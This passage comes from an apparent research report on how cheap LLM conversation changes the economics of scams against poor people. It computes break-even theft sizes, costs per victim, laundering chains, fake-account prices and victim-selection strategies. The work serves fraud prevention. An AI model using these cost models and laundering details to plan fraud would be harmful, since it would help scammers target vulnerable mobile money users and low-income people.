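Language is a bigger unknown. Squire tested only English. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that workers used ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian with native-level proficiency. All of these languages have a great deal of text online for a model to learn from, and none is native to sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia. That judgment came from the scammers' side, and nobody asked the victims whether the messages sounded right. None of the trials above measured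 persuasion in Swahili, Hausa, Bengali or Urdu, so their results may not hold in those languages. An awkward phrase might put people on guard, as the wrong personal details did in the American survey. The trials are more relevant to customers who use English every day in countries such as Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, where it is an official language.

Many mobile money customers read poorly, so a phone call reaches people whom a long text chat can't. Squire notes that Fang, Bowman and Kang built voice agents in 2024 that carried out common phone scams from start to finish, and that Badhe showed in 2025 that an agent could conduct full scam calls. These demonstrations show that software can complete a scam call, but not how often a shopkeeper in Kampala would stay on the line, or whether the software would cope with a bad connection and someone who switches between languages. The figure of 1.5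 cents per conversation covers only text, not calls.

A mobile money provider could fill part of this gap by copying the German design. With customers' agreement to take part in fraud training, it could send some of them messages written by local staff and others messages written by an LLM in the same language. Anyone who responded would get a warning instead of losing money. If 5% responded to the staff's messages, the provider would need about 900 people in each group to reliably detect that the LLM's response rate was half as high. It could run the same comparison with phone calls for customers who don't read easily.

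### Values for the estimate

In the table, a value counts as strong if it comes from actual computing bills or from several studies that agree. All other values count as weak.

| Quantity | Value | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Short text chat (c) | 1.5 cents, range 0.1 to 4 | strong |
| Text chat that runs to 12 turns (c) | 6 to 20 cents | weak |
| Two-month text relationship (c) | $15, range $1 to $40 | weak |
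| Tailored email (part of a) | 1 to 4 cents | strong |
| Phone call by a voice agent (c) | no figure | |
| AI's conversion rate as a multiple of a human's | 1, range 0.4 to 2.5 | weak |

To use the last row, an analyst multiplies the human conversion rate for a particular fraud by each end of the range. If workers in a compound convert 5% of the people they talk to, an AI would convert 2% to 12.5%. If a Ugandan caller succeeds once in 81 attempts, an AI would succeed roughly once in 200 to once in 30. A result that holds at both ends of the range is fairly safe. A result that holds only at the upper end depends on data from 22 volunteers who spoke good English, and needs a local test before anyone applies it to customers who speak Swahili or Bengali.

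## Counting the costs that AI does not remove

An AI conversation costs a cent or two, so the cost of talking to people no longer does much to make a $20 theft unprofitable. The scammer still has to get a message to someone (the reach cost a in the profit formula), receive the money through an account that doesn't lead back to the scammer (the cash-out share m), and replace the numbers and accounts that companies block (the penalty cost s). The victim's means also limit the sum stolen, L. Published figures usually cover only part of each term.

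### Getting a message in front of people

In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on scam and propaganda accounts it banned, OpenAI judges that the way a scam distributes its messages "plays a significant role" in its success, however much AI it uses. OpenAI admits that its evidence is fragmentary, but one of its propaganda cases supports this judgment. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, apparently because the accounts that posted them differed in popularity.

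An analyst can estimate the price of adverts. The articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* draw on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In late 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or about $1.30 per thousand adverts shown. This figure is rough. Meta says a related estimate, of its revenue from all scam and banned adverts, was too high because it included many legitimate ones.

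At that price, a scam needs a good pitch or a lot of luck to make money. If one viewer in a hundred replies and one in a hundred of those pays, the scammer has to buy 10,000 showings per victim. These cost $13, more than eight times the AI cost of about $1.50. If only one viewer in a thousand replies, the adverts cost $130 per victim, more than a $20 theft would bring in.

Adverts aimed at poor people may cost less than average, because Meta sells adverts by auction and most businesses would presumably bid less to reach people who have little to spend. But Meta charges more to advertisers that it suspects of fraud but isn't sure enough to ban, which raises a directly. There are no published estimates of the size of either effect. Some scammers evidently find it worth spending heavily on adverts, since four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had together been bringing it $67 million a month.

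Scammers can also avoid paying for adverts. Meta's staff estimated that users encountered 22 billion "organic" scam attempts a day, such as fake dating profiles and free classified listings. Each account used for these scams needs a phone number that can receive a confirmation code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* tracked sellers of these codes from July 2024 to July 2025. The average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. A code cost $0.08 for Meta, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

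A scammer can approach people in poor countries from a Facebook account registered in Russia, but WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, so a scammer who wants to look local there has to buy a local one. The Cambridge index gives the current price for every country, including Kenya and Bangladesh. The advertised price can mislead, because some sellers' codes often fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Platforms have learned to recognise cheap virtual numbers, so codes from physical SIM cards work best.

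Blocking adds to scammers' costs because whatever they have bought stops working sooner. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, tested a system in which an LLM poses as a victim and writes to known scammers. It contacted 2,638 email addresses that had sent scam messages, and 1,170 did not reply. About half of those 1,170, or more than one in five of all the addresses, had already stopped working.

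Lists of phone numbers must also cost money, but a fraudster can dial numbers in sequence instead. A fraudster who wants to know a person's age or bank balance beforehand needs a list with those details, which are worth more in a long fraud than in a call about a mistaken payment.

Security companies sometimes publish the cost of a complete kit, but these figures deserve little weight. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Human Security's estimate that a "phone farm", a bank of handsets or rented virtual phones controlled by one person, costs $2,790 a month. The company's own account of the same research, *When Fraud Becomes a Subscription* (Santos, 2026), gives a monthly budget of roughly $450. The figures may describe different set-ups, since the researchers priced two. With 100 victims a month, the lower figure adds $4.50 to the cost of each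 victim and the higher adds $27.90, so a $20 theft could be profitable at the first but would lose money at the second. Human Security also sells protection against this kind of fraud, so it has a reason to make fraud look cheap and easy.

### Collecting the money

A scammer who persuades someone to pay still needs a way to collect the money. *The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) describes how scam compounds in Southeast Asia buy this as a service. A broker, called a gateway company, takes an order stating the country and the expected amount, then finds a team of launderers, called a "motorcade", to handle it. The victim pays into a mule account that the motorcade supplies. The motorcade splits up the money, passes it through other accounts and usually converts it into a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. A dealer then exchanges the cryptocurrency for ordinary money.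 The broker and the motorcade each deduct a fee that depends on the amount, the countries involved and the risk.

Amerhauser and Thill give no percentages for the fees. The best available figure comes from an analysis by the blockchain-tracing firm Chainalysis, published in Asia Times, which found that dealers in openly criminal cryptocurrency sometimes sell it for 10–20% below the standard rate because the buyer takes on the risk of seizure. This discount covers only one stage of the process, so m is probably higher. The 30% in the invented example is possible, but no published figure supports it.

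The exact percentage has a limited effect on the break-even loss. Because L* is a cost divided by (1 − m), raising m from 10% to 30% increases L* by only 29%. A percentage cut also takes the same share of a $20 theft as of a $2,000 one, whereas a fixed cost per theft can make small thefts unprofitable. For example, a $5 charge to collect one payment takes a quarter of $20 but about 0.2% of $3,000.

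The main fixed cost is probably the mule account, because it doesn't last. *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking* (Andriyanto, Fioroni and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese case in which launderers sent small test payments to check that their accounts still worked, moved the stolen money on within minutes and switched to a new batch of accounts after a few days. In Britain, stolen money sometimes stays in a mule's account for no more than 15 minutes, according to *Following the Fraud*, from the London security institute RUSI. A scammer also has to give the account number to everyone who seems ready to pay, including people who are only pretending. The LLM that Siadati and colleagues tested got account details or similar financial information from about 32% of the scammers it engaged.

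How much the cost of obtaining accounts protects poor people depends on what gets an account closed. Suppose an account costs $20. If the provider closes it after two payments, it adds $10 to the cost of each victim, and $20 thefts are barely profitable. If it survives 50 payments, it adds 40 cents. A limit on the number of payments therefore protects poorer people much more than a limit on the total sum, because a thief who steals $20 at a time can take many payments before reaching the total.

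Launderers also have reason to prefer larger sums. The average romance scam payment in 2023 was $4,593, against $948 for impersonation scams, according to Amerhauser and Thill. An account that can take ten payments before it closes would handle nearly $46,000 from romance victims or about $200 from typical mobile money victims. Chainalysis found that laundering services that rely on people to move the money process large transfers first and handle small ones less efficiently. A scammer can get round this by collecting the proceeds of many small thefts in one wallet and handing over the total, but the provider can freeze the money while it is there.

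AI might make money mules easier to find. Many are ordinary people who answer adverts to rent out their accounts. The CFTC, an American financial regulator, warns that others are job seekers who think they are processing payments, or victims of romance scams who think they are helping a friend. An LLM can handle the conversations needed to recruit them as well as it handles those used in scams. But it can't supply the identity documents, and a mule whose account has been frozen is of little further use.

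### What a local caller has left

Mobile money fraudsters in the same country as their victims can skip most of this chain. The payment arrives in a wallet registered to someone else, and a local agent pays it out as cash. The provider charges for the withdrawal, and an agent who knows where the money came from may want a share, though nobody outside the trade seems to know how large.

The earlier estimate for Uganda, in which a week of calls brought in $66 from three thefts, left out the costs of airtime and cashing out. If cashing out takes 20% of the stolen money and each of the week's 240 attempts costs a cent, the caller keeps about $50, still more than twice the median household's weekly income. At ten cents an attempt, the caller keeps about $29. In the more pessimistic version, with one victim a week, the caller keeps $15 at a cent an attempt and loses $6 at ten cents.

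If one attempt in 81 succeeds, each extra cent per attempt adds 81 cents to the cost per victim. A caller with no other work can ignore the value of their time but still has to pay for airtime. A fraudster who uses AI to make thousands of calls also has to pay for it, on a larger scale. At 10,000 attempts a day and ten cents each, the fraudster would spend $1,000 a day to steal about $2,700, and would need wallets that can receive about 120 payments a day.

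### How much one poor person can lose

Mobile money providers limit the size of a transfer, the amount a customer can move in a day and the balance a wallet can hold. Customers who have shown less proof of identity usually get lower limits. Judging by the median losses of under $30, most poor victims run out of money before they reach these limits. The limits matter more for thieves, because one thief's wallet receives money from many victims.

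The overdrafts and mobile loans that many customers use can raise L above the victim's balance. If a customer has $12 and can borrow $20, a caller who talks the customer through the loan as well as the transfer can steal $32. The loan adds only a few minutes to the call. Borrowing limits typically depend on how customers have used the service and repaid earlier loans, so reliable customers can lose the most.

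Repeat payments raise L differently, by drawing on money the victim doesn't have yet. One example is an operation OpenAI calls "Date Bait", which very likely ran from Cambodia and aimed adverts for a fake dating agency at Indonesian men. An AI chatbot first chatted with the people who clicked, and human workers using ChatGPT took over later. A "mentor" then set each victim tasks that required larger and larger payments, followed by invented fees. The scammers estimated how much they could take from each person in a final demand, which they called the "kill", and blocked the victim once nothing was left. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200 (OpenAI gives $12,000, apparently by mistake).

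OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' own messages suggest it took in thousands of dollars a day. If it took $3,000 a day from 300 victims a month, the average victim lost about $300. The $3,000 and the 300 are guesses within OpenAI's ranges, and the company couldn't verify what the scammers wrote.

Instalments matter in the formula because the scammer pays for reach only once. Someone who loses $10 four times over a month loses $40, but the adverts, the first contact and the failed conversations with other people cost the same as for a single $10 theft. The scammer's only extra costs are the later messages and cash-outs. A compound worker with a quota drops a victim whose money has gone, but software can keep in touch until payday for a few cents. L is then limited by what the victim can earn and borrow over the length of the fraud,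 minus living expenses. A typical Ugandan household earns about $96 a month.

Some scammers go back to people who have already paid. In another operation that OpenAI describes, the scammers posed as law firms that recover stolen money and asked for a 15% "service fee" before releasing it. Andriyanto and colleagues also count fake recovery agents among the compounds' sources of income. A fraudster with a list of past victims can reach them cheaply and will probably find them easier to persuade. The second theft belongs in the victim's original L if the same group commits both, and in a separate calculation if the group has sold the list.

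### Why small thefts carry little risk

A Brazilian case shows how a fraud can take small sums from many people without much conversation. Ely's *Brazilian scammers, raking in millions, used Gisele Bundchen deepfakes on Instagram ads* reports that police arrested four suspects over adverts in which AI imitations of the model Gisele Bündchen and other celebrities promoted products that didn't exist. One advert offered free suitcases to buyers who paid the shipping. Most victims lost less than 100 reais ($19) and didn't report it. A police officer said this gave the group "statistical immunity", because its members knew most victims would stay silent. Brazil's financial intelligence agency identified more than 20 million reais ($3.9 million) in suspicious funds.

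If all that money came in payments of less than 100 reais, there were more than 200,000 of them. The true number may be lower, because the group also ran fake betting sites, where people could have lost more at a time.

CNN Brasil's *Group used deepfake of Gisele Bündchen to commit million-dollar scams* (2025) also reports that, besides running adverts, the group gained reach by tagging an influencer with more than 110,000 followers in its posts. Its alleged leader also sold lessons in fraud on Instagram. The police obtained 26 court orders, including seven arrest warrants, and three of the people they wanted were still at large. The courts allowed the police to freeze up to 210 million reais, which is a limit and not an estimate of the group's takings.

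According to heise online's *Brazil*, the investigation began in August 2024 with one complaint about 44.57 reais, or about $8.50. The arrests came more than a year later. At Meta's average price, $8.50 buys about 6,500 showings of an advert, so one such victim per 6,500 showings would have covered the group's advertising costs. The group used AI for the celebrity's face, but it needed no LLM to talk to victims because a website took the payments.

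The chance of being arrested for small thefts can't be worked out from this case. The police heard from very few victims, but a single $8.50 complaint was enough to get the group caught, and groups that are never caught don't appear in police statements. The police also didn't say how much the victims earned. The thefts were about the size of the median Kenyan loss, but some victims may have been well off and not bothered to complain about $8.50.

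Platforms rarely make up for the lack of policing. According to the documents that Reuters saw, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports that users made each week about scammers messaging them. Meta says it has since improved and that user reports of scam adverts fell by 58% in 18 months.

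For most small-scale fraudsters, losing accounts is a larger cost than the risk of arrest, but it is still modest. If a $1.02 WhatsApp account lasts for 100 conversations and one conversation in a hundred ends in payment, replacing accounts costs about $1 per victim, less than the AI does. If an account lasts for only ten conversations, replacing accounts costs about $10 per victim, half of a typical mobile money loss. In the invented example, scammers would go back to implausible openings, such as the Nigerian prince story, only if each person who didn't pay cost them more than $2.75. At these prices, every such person would have to get nearly three WhatsApp accounts closed, so exposure alone probably won't bring those openings back.

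Scam compounds also pay police for protection. Amerhauser and Thill cite a trafficking victim who said that the manager of a compound in O'Smach, Cambodia, paid the local police $30,000 a month. If the compound defrauded 50 people a month of $3,000 each, the bribe would come to $600 a person. If it took only $20 from each, the bribe would be 30 times the amount stolen. But the police are paid to overlook a building full of captive workers, which someone running an LLM from a flat does not have.

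### Which cost limits the scammer first

The table gives the figures the estimate can use. Here a figure counts as strong if it comes from prices that sellers actually charged, and as weak if someone had to infer it or had a stake in it.

| Term | Published figure | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Advert shown once (a) | about 0.13 cents | weak |
| Fake account (a or s, counted once) | $0.08 for Meta, $1.02 for WhatsApp | strong |
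| Phone farm (a) | $450 or $2,790 a month | weak |
| Airtime per attempt (a) | no figure | |
| Cash-out share (m) | 10–20% for one stage | weak |
| Price and life of a mule account (s) | no price; a few days in one Chinese case | weak |
| Expected cost of arrest (s) | no figure | |

When conversation costs almost nothing, the cost of reaching victims is likely to be the first limit on short frauds against poor people. Scammers can afford to answer everyone who replies, but not to advertise to people who seldom reply and have only $20 to lose. The reply rate r and the conversion rate q then matter more than the price of the LLM. Loans and instalments let scammers take more from each victim, so they can spend more on reaching people before the fraud becomes unprofitable.

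If scammers can reach people cheaply, perhaps through free posts or a local caller's phone, they find victims faster than they find usable accounts to receive the money. Cashing out then limits how much they can steal. Foreign scammers would probably reach that limit sooner than local ones because they need wallets in the victim's country. The Chainalysis analysis found one launderer advertising transfers in five African countries, so the service exists, but its price for small sums is unknown.

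Cash-out would limit long frauds before reach did. A reach cost of $13 or even $130 is minor when the victim loses $3,000. But if accounts were scarce, scammers would save them for their largest thefts, which could still leave poorer people out of long frauds after AI has made the conversation almost free.

In both cases, arrest is likely to come last, and mostly for groups that grow. A group that takes $8.50 from each victim has to defraud a great many people to get rich, and one of them may go to the police.

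## Calculating the smallest theft that pays

The break-even loss L* depends on six quantities, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. The base case is a text fraud in which either a compound worker or an LLM can conduct a fairly long conversation.

| Input | Base value | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cost (a) | $0.01 per person | estimated from the cost of sending email |
| Reply rate (r) | 2% | assumed |
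| Conversion rate (q) | 1% of those who reply | assumed |
| Conversation cost (c), worker | 4 hours at $1.54 an hour | hours assumed, pay estimated |
| Conversation cost (c), AI | $0.05 | measured for short text chats, rounded up |
| Cash-out share (m) | 30% | assumed; one stage alone takes 10–20% |
| Penalty cost (s) | $5 per victim | assumed |

The reach cost comes from Heiding and colleagues, who point out that spam filters start blocking a web domain after about 100 emails and that a new domain costs about $1, or about a cent per email. Reaching someone through a dating site may cost about the same. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed said the identity documents behind a fake profile often cost $70 to $100, or about a cent per person if the profile reaches 10,000 people before the site removes it. The hourly pay is slightly below the $1.76 that Akshit earned when he met his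 target, and it leaves out the cost of guarding and housing the worker.

### From a worker to an LLM

With a worker, the scammer spends 50 cents reaching the 50 people needed to get one reply. The conversation costs another $6.16 (four times $1.54), so each reply costs $6.66. Only one reply in a hundred ends in payment, so each victim costs $666, or $671 with the penalty cost. The scammer keeps 70% of what the victim loses, so L* is $671/0.7, or about $959.

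The hours per reply and the conversion rate are both guesses, but L* depends almost entirely on their ratio. For example, 20 hours per reply and a 5% conversion rate would give almost the same L*. The guesses used here imply $616 of labour per victim, close to the $690 estimated from compound quotas.

If an LLM holds the conversation for five cents, the fraudster spends 55 cents per reply and $55 per victim, or $60 with the penalty. L*, the smallest theft that pays, falls to about $86. If the conversation is free, L* is about $79.

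Nearly all of the fall in L* comes from replacing the human worker with AI, and further cuts in the price of AI add very little. Of the $60 a scammer spends per victim when using AI, $50 goes toward reaching 5,000 people to find one who pays. An LLM 13 times cheaper would lower L* from $86 to $79, while halving the reach cost would lower it to $50 and doubling the conversion rate would lower it to $46. A scammer already using AI who wants to steal smaller sums therefore needs cheaper or more persuasive messages.

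This comparison overstates the LLM's advantage, because five cents pays for only about ten replies at the average price in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, and a worker can do more than that in four hours. The Associated Press's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes a compound that gave its workers four days to make each target fall in love. An LLM that sent 50 messages a day for four days would cost about $1 per person, and L* would be $221. That is more than twice the base figure for AI but less than a quarter of the figure for a worker.

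A compound can also get much of the saving without replacing any workers. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the worker in the Associated Press investigation, used software built on American AI models to chat with more than 100 people at once. According to his records, he approached about 50,000 people in a month. If 2% of them replied and he worked the same 455 hours a month as Akshit, he had about 27 minutes for each person who replied, at a cost of 70 cents in pay. At a 1% conversion rate, L* would be about $179. His records don't show how many people paid, and a worker handling 100 chats at once may persuade a smaller share of people than one who has four hours for each.

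### A task scam

Task scams have a cost that the other frauds lack, because the scammer pays the victim first. Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026) measured this in *Anansi* by having LLMs pose as job seekers and answer scam recruiters. They contacted 7,028 scammer phone numbers, mostly from American reports, and got replies from 1,901. The recruiters typically offered $250 to $500 a day for rating products or liking videos, then passed the victim to a "trainer" for a 30- to 60-minute session. Many scammers paid $3 to $15 for the first tasks and then demanded deposits in cryptocurrency. They returned the first small deposits with a "profit" and then asked for $100, $300, and $800 or more.

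The payout belongs in the conversation cost because the scammer pays it before knowing who will send money back. If one in five people who reply does the tasks and gets $9, the payout adds $1.80 to the cost of every reply. If a worker also spends an average of an hour per reply and the other base values stay the same, each reply costs $3.84 and L* is about $556. With a five-cent LLM instead of the worker, each reply costs $2.35 and L* is about $343.

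AI cuts the threshold, L*, by less than 40% here because $180 of the scammer's $240 cost per victim goes to people who do the tasks. The threshold depends more on the size of this payout than on the price of the AI. L* is $171 when the scammer pays each person $3 and $514 when the payout is $15.

Without payouts, the LLM's L* would return to $86. A scammer who only wanted a low threshold would therefore make payouts only if they raised the conversion rate from 1% to more than about 4.3%. Payouts may well raise it that much, since a person who has received real money has a reason to believe in the job. Payouts also make sense for a scammer who wants larger sums and doesn't mind a high threshold.

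The payments that Pitumpe and Rahmati traced support the second explanation. Their system collected 354 cryptocurrency addresses that had received $12.3 million. The median Bitcoin address received $3,240 and had 11 transactions, while the median Ethereum address received $10,105 and had 34. Dividing these medians gives roughly $300 a transaction for both currencies, though the method is rough. Someone who pays twice has lost about $600, enough to cover even the worker's threshold. Someone who can pay only the first $100 costs the scammer money with or without AI, especially if the scammer returns that deposit to win their trust.

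### A small advance fee by mobile money

The third case is a local caller who asks mobile money customers for a processing fee. The Ugandan figures cover attempts instead of replies, so the calculation includes the cost of a conversation in every attempt and uses a success rate of one in 81 attempts. Each attempt takes ten minutes, which costs nine cents at 55 cents an hour, and uses an assumed cent of airtime. Cashing out takes an assumed 20% of the stolen money, and replacing blocked numbers costs an assumed $1 per victim.

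On those figures L* is about $12, well below the typical Ugandan victim's loss of $22. If an LLM handled each attempt for five cents, L* would fall to $7. Nearly all the customers this caller could profitably defraud with an LLM were already profitable to defraud without one, so AI makes the caller more productive but doesn't add a new class of victim. If callers succeed only once in 240 attempts, as in the more pessimistic version of the Ugandan estimate, L* is $32 when they use their own time and $19 when they use the LLM, so AI would push the threshold below the typical loss.

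L* falls further for a foreign compound making the same calls. Ten minutes of its labour costs 85 cents, so its L* is about $107 with the base penalty and cash-out share. A five-cent LLM lowers that to $14. If only one attempt in 240 succeeded, L* with the LLM would be $28, which is too high for the typical victim but well below the mean loss of about $62. The compound would have to be as convincing as a local caller, reach people for a cent each and find wallets in Uganda, and any of these could be harder than it sounds.

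Most of these frauds are phone calls, and calls by voice agents have no published price, but an analyst can start from a target L* and work out the price needed to reach it. If the compound succeeds once in 81 attempts, a voice agent has to cost less than about 12 cents per attempt to bring L* below $22. Most attempts end within seconds, so this price is an average over all attempts, including unanswered calls.

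### Who newly falls within range

| Fraud | L* with a worker or caller | L* with AI | Share of a median Ugandan household's monthly income, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text fraud, base case | $959 | $86 | 90% |
| Task scam | $556 | $343 | 360% |
| Mobile money fee, local caller | $12 | $7 | 8% |
| Mobile money fee, foreign compound | $107 | $14 | 15% |

This calculation uses the monthly income of $96 from the areas surveyed in Uganda. Minimum-wage workers in Myanmar earn a similar amount. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, a casino job in the border town of Laukkai paid $1,035 a month, more than most of these workers earn in a year, so most earn less than $87 a month. A theft of $86 would take almost all of a month's pay.

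Typical wallet balances would be a better measure than income, but providers seldom publish them, and the available industry figures cover payments instead. The Guardian Nigeria's *Mobile money doubles in four years, records $2tr transaction in 2025* (2026) puts the average mobile money transaction at $15.90 in 2024. GSMA's *The State of the Industry Report 2026* (2026) reports more than $2.1 trillion in mobile money transactions in 2025, or about $295 a month for each active account. That total counts the same dollar each time someone deposits, sends or withdraws it, and business accounts raise the average. If each dollar is counted three times, about $100 a month passes through the average account, and less passes through a poor customer's account.

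A typical mobile money customer receives little more than $86 in a month. Four in five Kenyan users said they would struggle to find $100 within a month even in an emergency. A few could borrow the difference, but the long text fraud is still unprofitable against most of them with AI. The mean losses in the Ugandan and Kenyan surveys, $62 to $65, are also below the threshold.

Cheap AI conversation makes the long fraud profitable against people who can lose between $86 and $959. In poorer countries, these are mostly people with salaries, savings or good credit. In rich countries, they include poor people. The US poverty line for someone living alone was $15,650 in 2025, or about $1,300 a month. At that income, $86 is about 7% of a month's money, while $959 is almost three quarters, which few people have available. On these assumptions, cheap AI conversation affects poor people in rich countries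 most through long frauds. It affects mobile money customers mainly if foreign operations take up the short frauds that local callers already run.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes a single input of the base case and leaves the others alone.

| Change | L* with a worker | L* with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | $959 | $86 |
| Reply rate 0.5% | $1,173 | $300 |
| Reply rate 5% | $916 | $43 |
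| Conversion rate 0.5% | $1,910 | $164 |
| Conversion rate 5% | $197 | $23 |
| Penalty cost $1 | $953 | $80 |
| Penalty cost $20 | $980 | $107 |

The reply rate r hardly affects the smallest profitable theft for a scammer who pays workers, because finding someone to talk to costs so much less than talking to them. If r falls from 2% to 0.5%, that threshold rises by 22% for a scammer who pays workers, but more than triples for one who uses an LLM. A rough estimate of r is therefore enough to draw useful conclusions about fraud before AI, but not about fraud after it.

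The conversion rate affects L* for both the LLM and the worker. In the trials, AI was between 0.4 and 2.5 times as persuasive as a human. Applying that range to the base rate of 1% gives the LLM an L* between $39 and $204. This covers most of the incomes relevant to poor people's losses, but the main comparison still holds. The LLM's L* would rise to $959 only if it persuaded about one-twelfth as many people as a worker.

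The long fraud would pay at $22, the typical Ugandan victim's loss, if its conversion rate were about 5% or its reply rate about 18%, with everything else unchanged. Doubling both rates is more plausible and would lower the smallest theft that pays to $29.

### When people grow wary or scammers crowd in

The base case assumes that one scammer's messages don't affect anybody else's. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, argue that phishers usually do reduce one another's returns, and they borrow an economic model of fishing to show why. Phishers draw on a shared pool of money that refills slowly. Every theft shrinks the pool by more than the sum stolen, because the victim becomes careful with whatever is left. No phisher can keep others out, so newcomers arrive until phishers earn, on average, no more per hour than they could elsewhere.

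A cheaper method upsets this balance only briefly. The first phishers to use it make a profit, others copy them, and total effort rises until the return falls to the new, lower cost. Past a certain level of effort, the total stolen also falls, just as the total catch falls when too many boats fish for the same cod. Herley and Florêncio therefore interpret a rise in phishing attempts as a sign of poor returns.

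Crowding lowers r and q in the formula. Suppose AI scammers find a group of people who would lose $300 on average. At the base values, each victim brings in $210 after cash-out and costs $60, for a profit of $150. That profit attracts more scammers, who message the same people. Once the reply rate falls to 0.5%, L* reaches $300 and the profit is gone. If the people who reply also become harder to fool, the reply rate doesn't have to fall that far. Halving both r and q raises L* to $307.

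Crowding first protects the people with the least money to steal, because they fall below the rising threshold while people with more are still worth defrauding. They would still get a great many messages in the meantime. The prediction that total theft falls also depends on the pool of victims already being crowded with fraudsters. Long frauds have mostly passed over poor people, so extra effort aimed at them would at first increase the total stolen. Poor people could lose more for some years before the returns declined, and Herley and Florêncio offer no way to estimate how many.

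They also expect phishers with few other ways of earning to drive out those from richer places, because the poorer phishers will keep working for a lower return. In short frauds, that favours a Ugandan caller over a compound with costs of $5 an hour. If an LLM costs both of them five cents a conversation, the caller loses much of this advantage but still has cheaper cash-out and the right accent.

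Scammers may still attempt thefts below the break-even amount. Herley and Florêncio note that people stay in unprofitable trades when they hope for a lucky strike or misjudge their prospects. Herley adds that a beginner can't easily tell bad luck from a bad scheme. In his example, an attack costs $20 and succeeds once in a thousand tries, so an attacker with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. At the base conversion rate, a scammer who has talked to 100 people still has a 37% chance of having found no victim. Talking to that many people costs $666 with a worker and $55 with an LLM. Beginners can afford many more failures at the lower price, so some will keep trying to defraud people from whom they can't expect to profit.

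### Common errors in the estimate

Four mistakes can each change the answer enough to reverse a conclusion about poor people.

1. Taking the conversion rate from a simulation. With the 61% from *I Do Intend to Deliver*, the base case gives an L* of about $8 instead of $86. With the 46% of volunteers who installed an app at the request of the LLM that Gressel and colleagues tested, it gives $9. Neither group was parting with real money. *I Do Intend to Deliver* describes another such test, OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which a model playing the victim has just received $100 and has to decide how to spend it. A person with a $20 balance and rent due is in a very different position. Until someone measures payments, rates of 0.5% to 5% are safer.

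2. Leaving out cash-out and penalties. Without m and s, L* in the AI case is $55, and everyone who can lose between $55 and $86 wrongly appears to be worth defrauding. Published profit estimates often do this. Heiding and colleagues count $136 for each successful phish, with nothing for launderers. They also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they say probably makes their profits too high. Taking off 30% and $5 reduces the $136 to about $90.

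3. Counting a trafficked worker as free. With c at zero, L* is already $79 before AI arrives, and a five-cent LLM appears to raise it. That ignores what the compound spends on the worker and the richer people the worker could be talking to. Overcorrecting is possible too. At the full $5 an hour, four hours per reply and a 1% conversion rate would mean $2,000 of labour per victim, about three times what the quotas imply. An analyst who raises the hourly cost should therefore also lower the hours or raise the conversion rate.

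4. Reading "profitable" as "most profitable". A theft above L* covers its costs, but the scammer may have something better to do with the same advert or account.

### When richer targets still come first

Suppose a scammer with an LLM has $1,000 to spend on messages and can target either people who would lose $1,000 each or people who would lose $100 each. In either group, the budget reaches 100,000 people, and the base rates give 2,000 replies and 20 victims. After all costs, the scammer makes $12,800 from the richer group and $200 from the poorer group. Both thefts are above the break-even size of $86, but a scammer who can't send more messages will spend the whole budget on the richer group.

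The difference is so large that a scammer choosing between the groups would still target the richer one even if it became much harder to defraud. The choice would change only if the richer group's reply rate fell from 2% to about 0.17%, or if the cost of reaching each person in it rose from one cent to more than 11 cents. This might happen if enough scammers targeted the same wealthy people. A scammer who can buy unlimited messages at the same price doesn't have to choose and will target both groups.

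A shortage of money mules has a similar effect. Suppose an account can receive ten payments before the bank closes it. After the other costs, the scammer keeps $6,400 from ten victims who lose $1,000 each, but only $100 from ten who lose $100 each. If the account costs more than $100 beyond the penalty already counted, stealing from the poorer victims loses money. Mobile money wallets that only accept small transfers don't create this preference for richer victims, because nobody can use them for a $1,000 theft.

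To prefer richer people, a scammer also has to know who they are, and a caller who dials numbers in sequence doesn't. An LLM can find out at little cost by asking about a person's job and savings during the chat. Suppose half the people who reply would lose $1,000 and half would lose $100, and accounts are scarce. A scammer who takes money from everyone makes an average of $325 per payment received. One who talks to everyone but takes money only from the richer half makes $585, after paying for all the conversations with the poorer half. With workers, the same policy would cost $1,332 in messages and wages for each $1,000 theft, so workers have to drop poor people after a few messages. An LLM can talk to poor people to the end and still not take their money, as long as the scammer has a better use for the account.

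## Checking the estimate against whom scammers now target

If the break-even figures are roughly right, cheap AI conversation should draw scam compounds towards people who can lose a few hundred dollars. It should matter less to most mobile money customers, whom local callers already defraud. Compounds would then write to people on modest incomes, in countries and languages they used to skip, and some of those people would pay. There is now good evidence that compounds write to these people but much less that these people pay, and American loss figures point mostly to older and richer victims.

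### Fifty thousand approaches in a month

The fullest record comes from Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker whose software let him chat with more than 100 people at once. He smuggled his records out of Myanmar and gave them to the Associated Press. The AP's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) reports that he approached some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month, posing as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. His targets included a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a dairy farmer in Georgia, a security guard in Poland, a building painter in Germany and a student in Indonesia.

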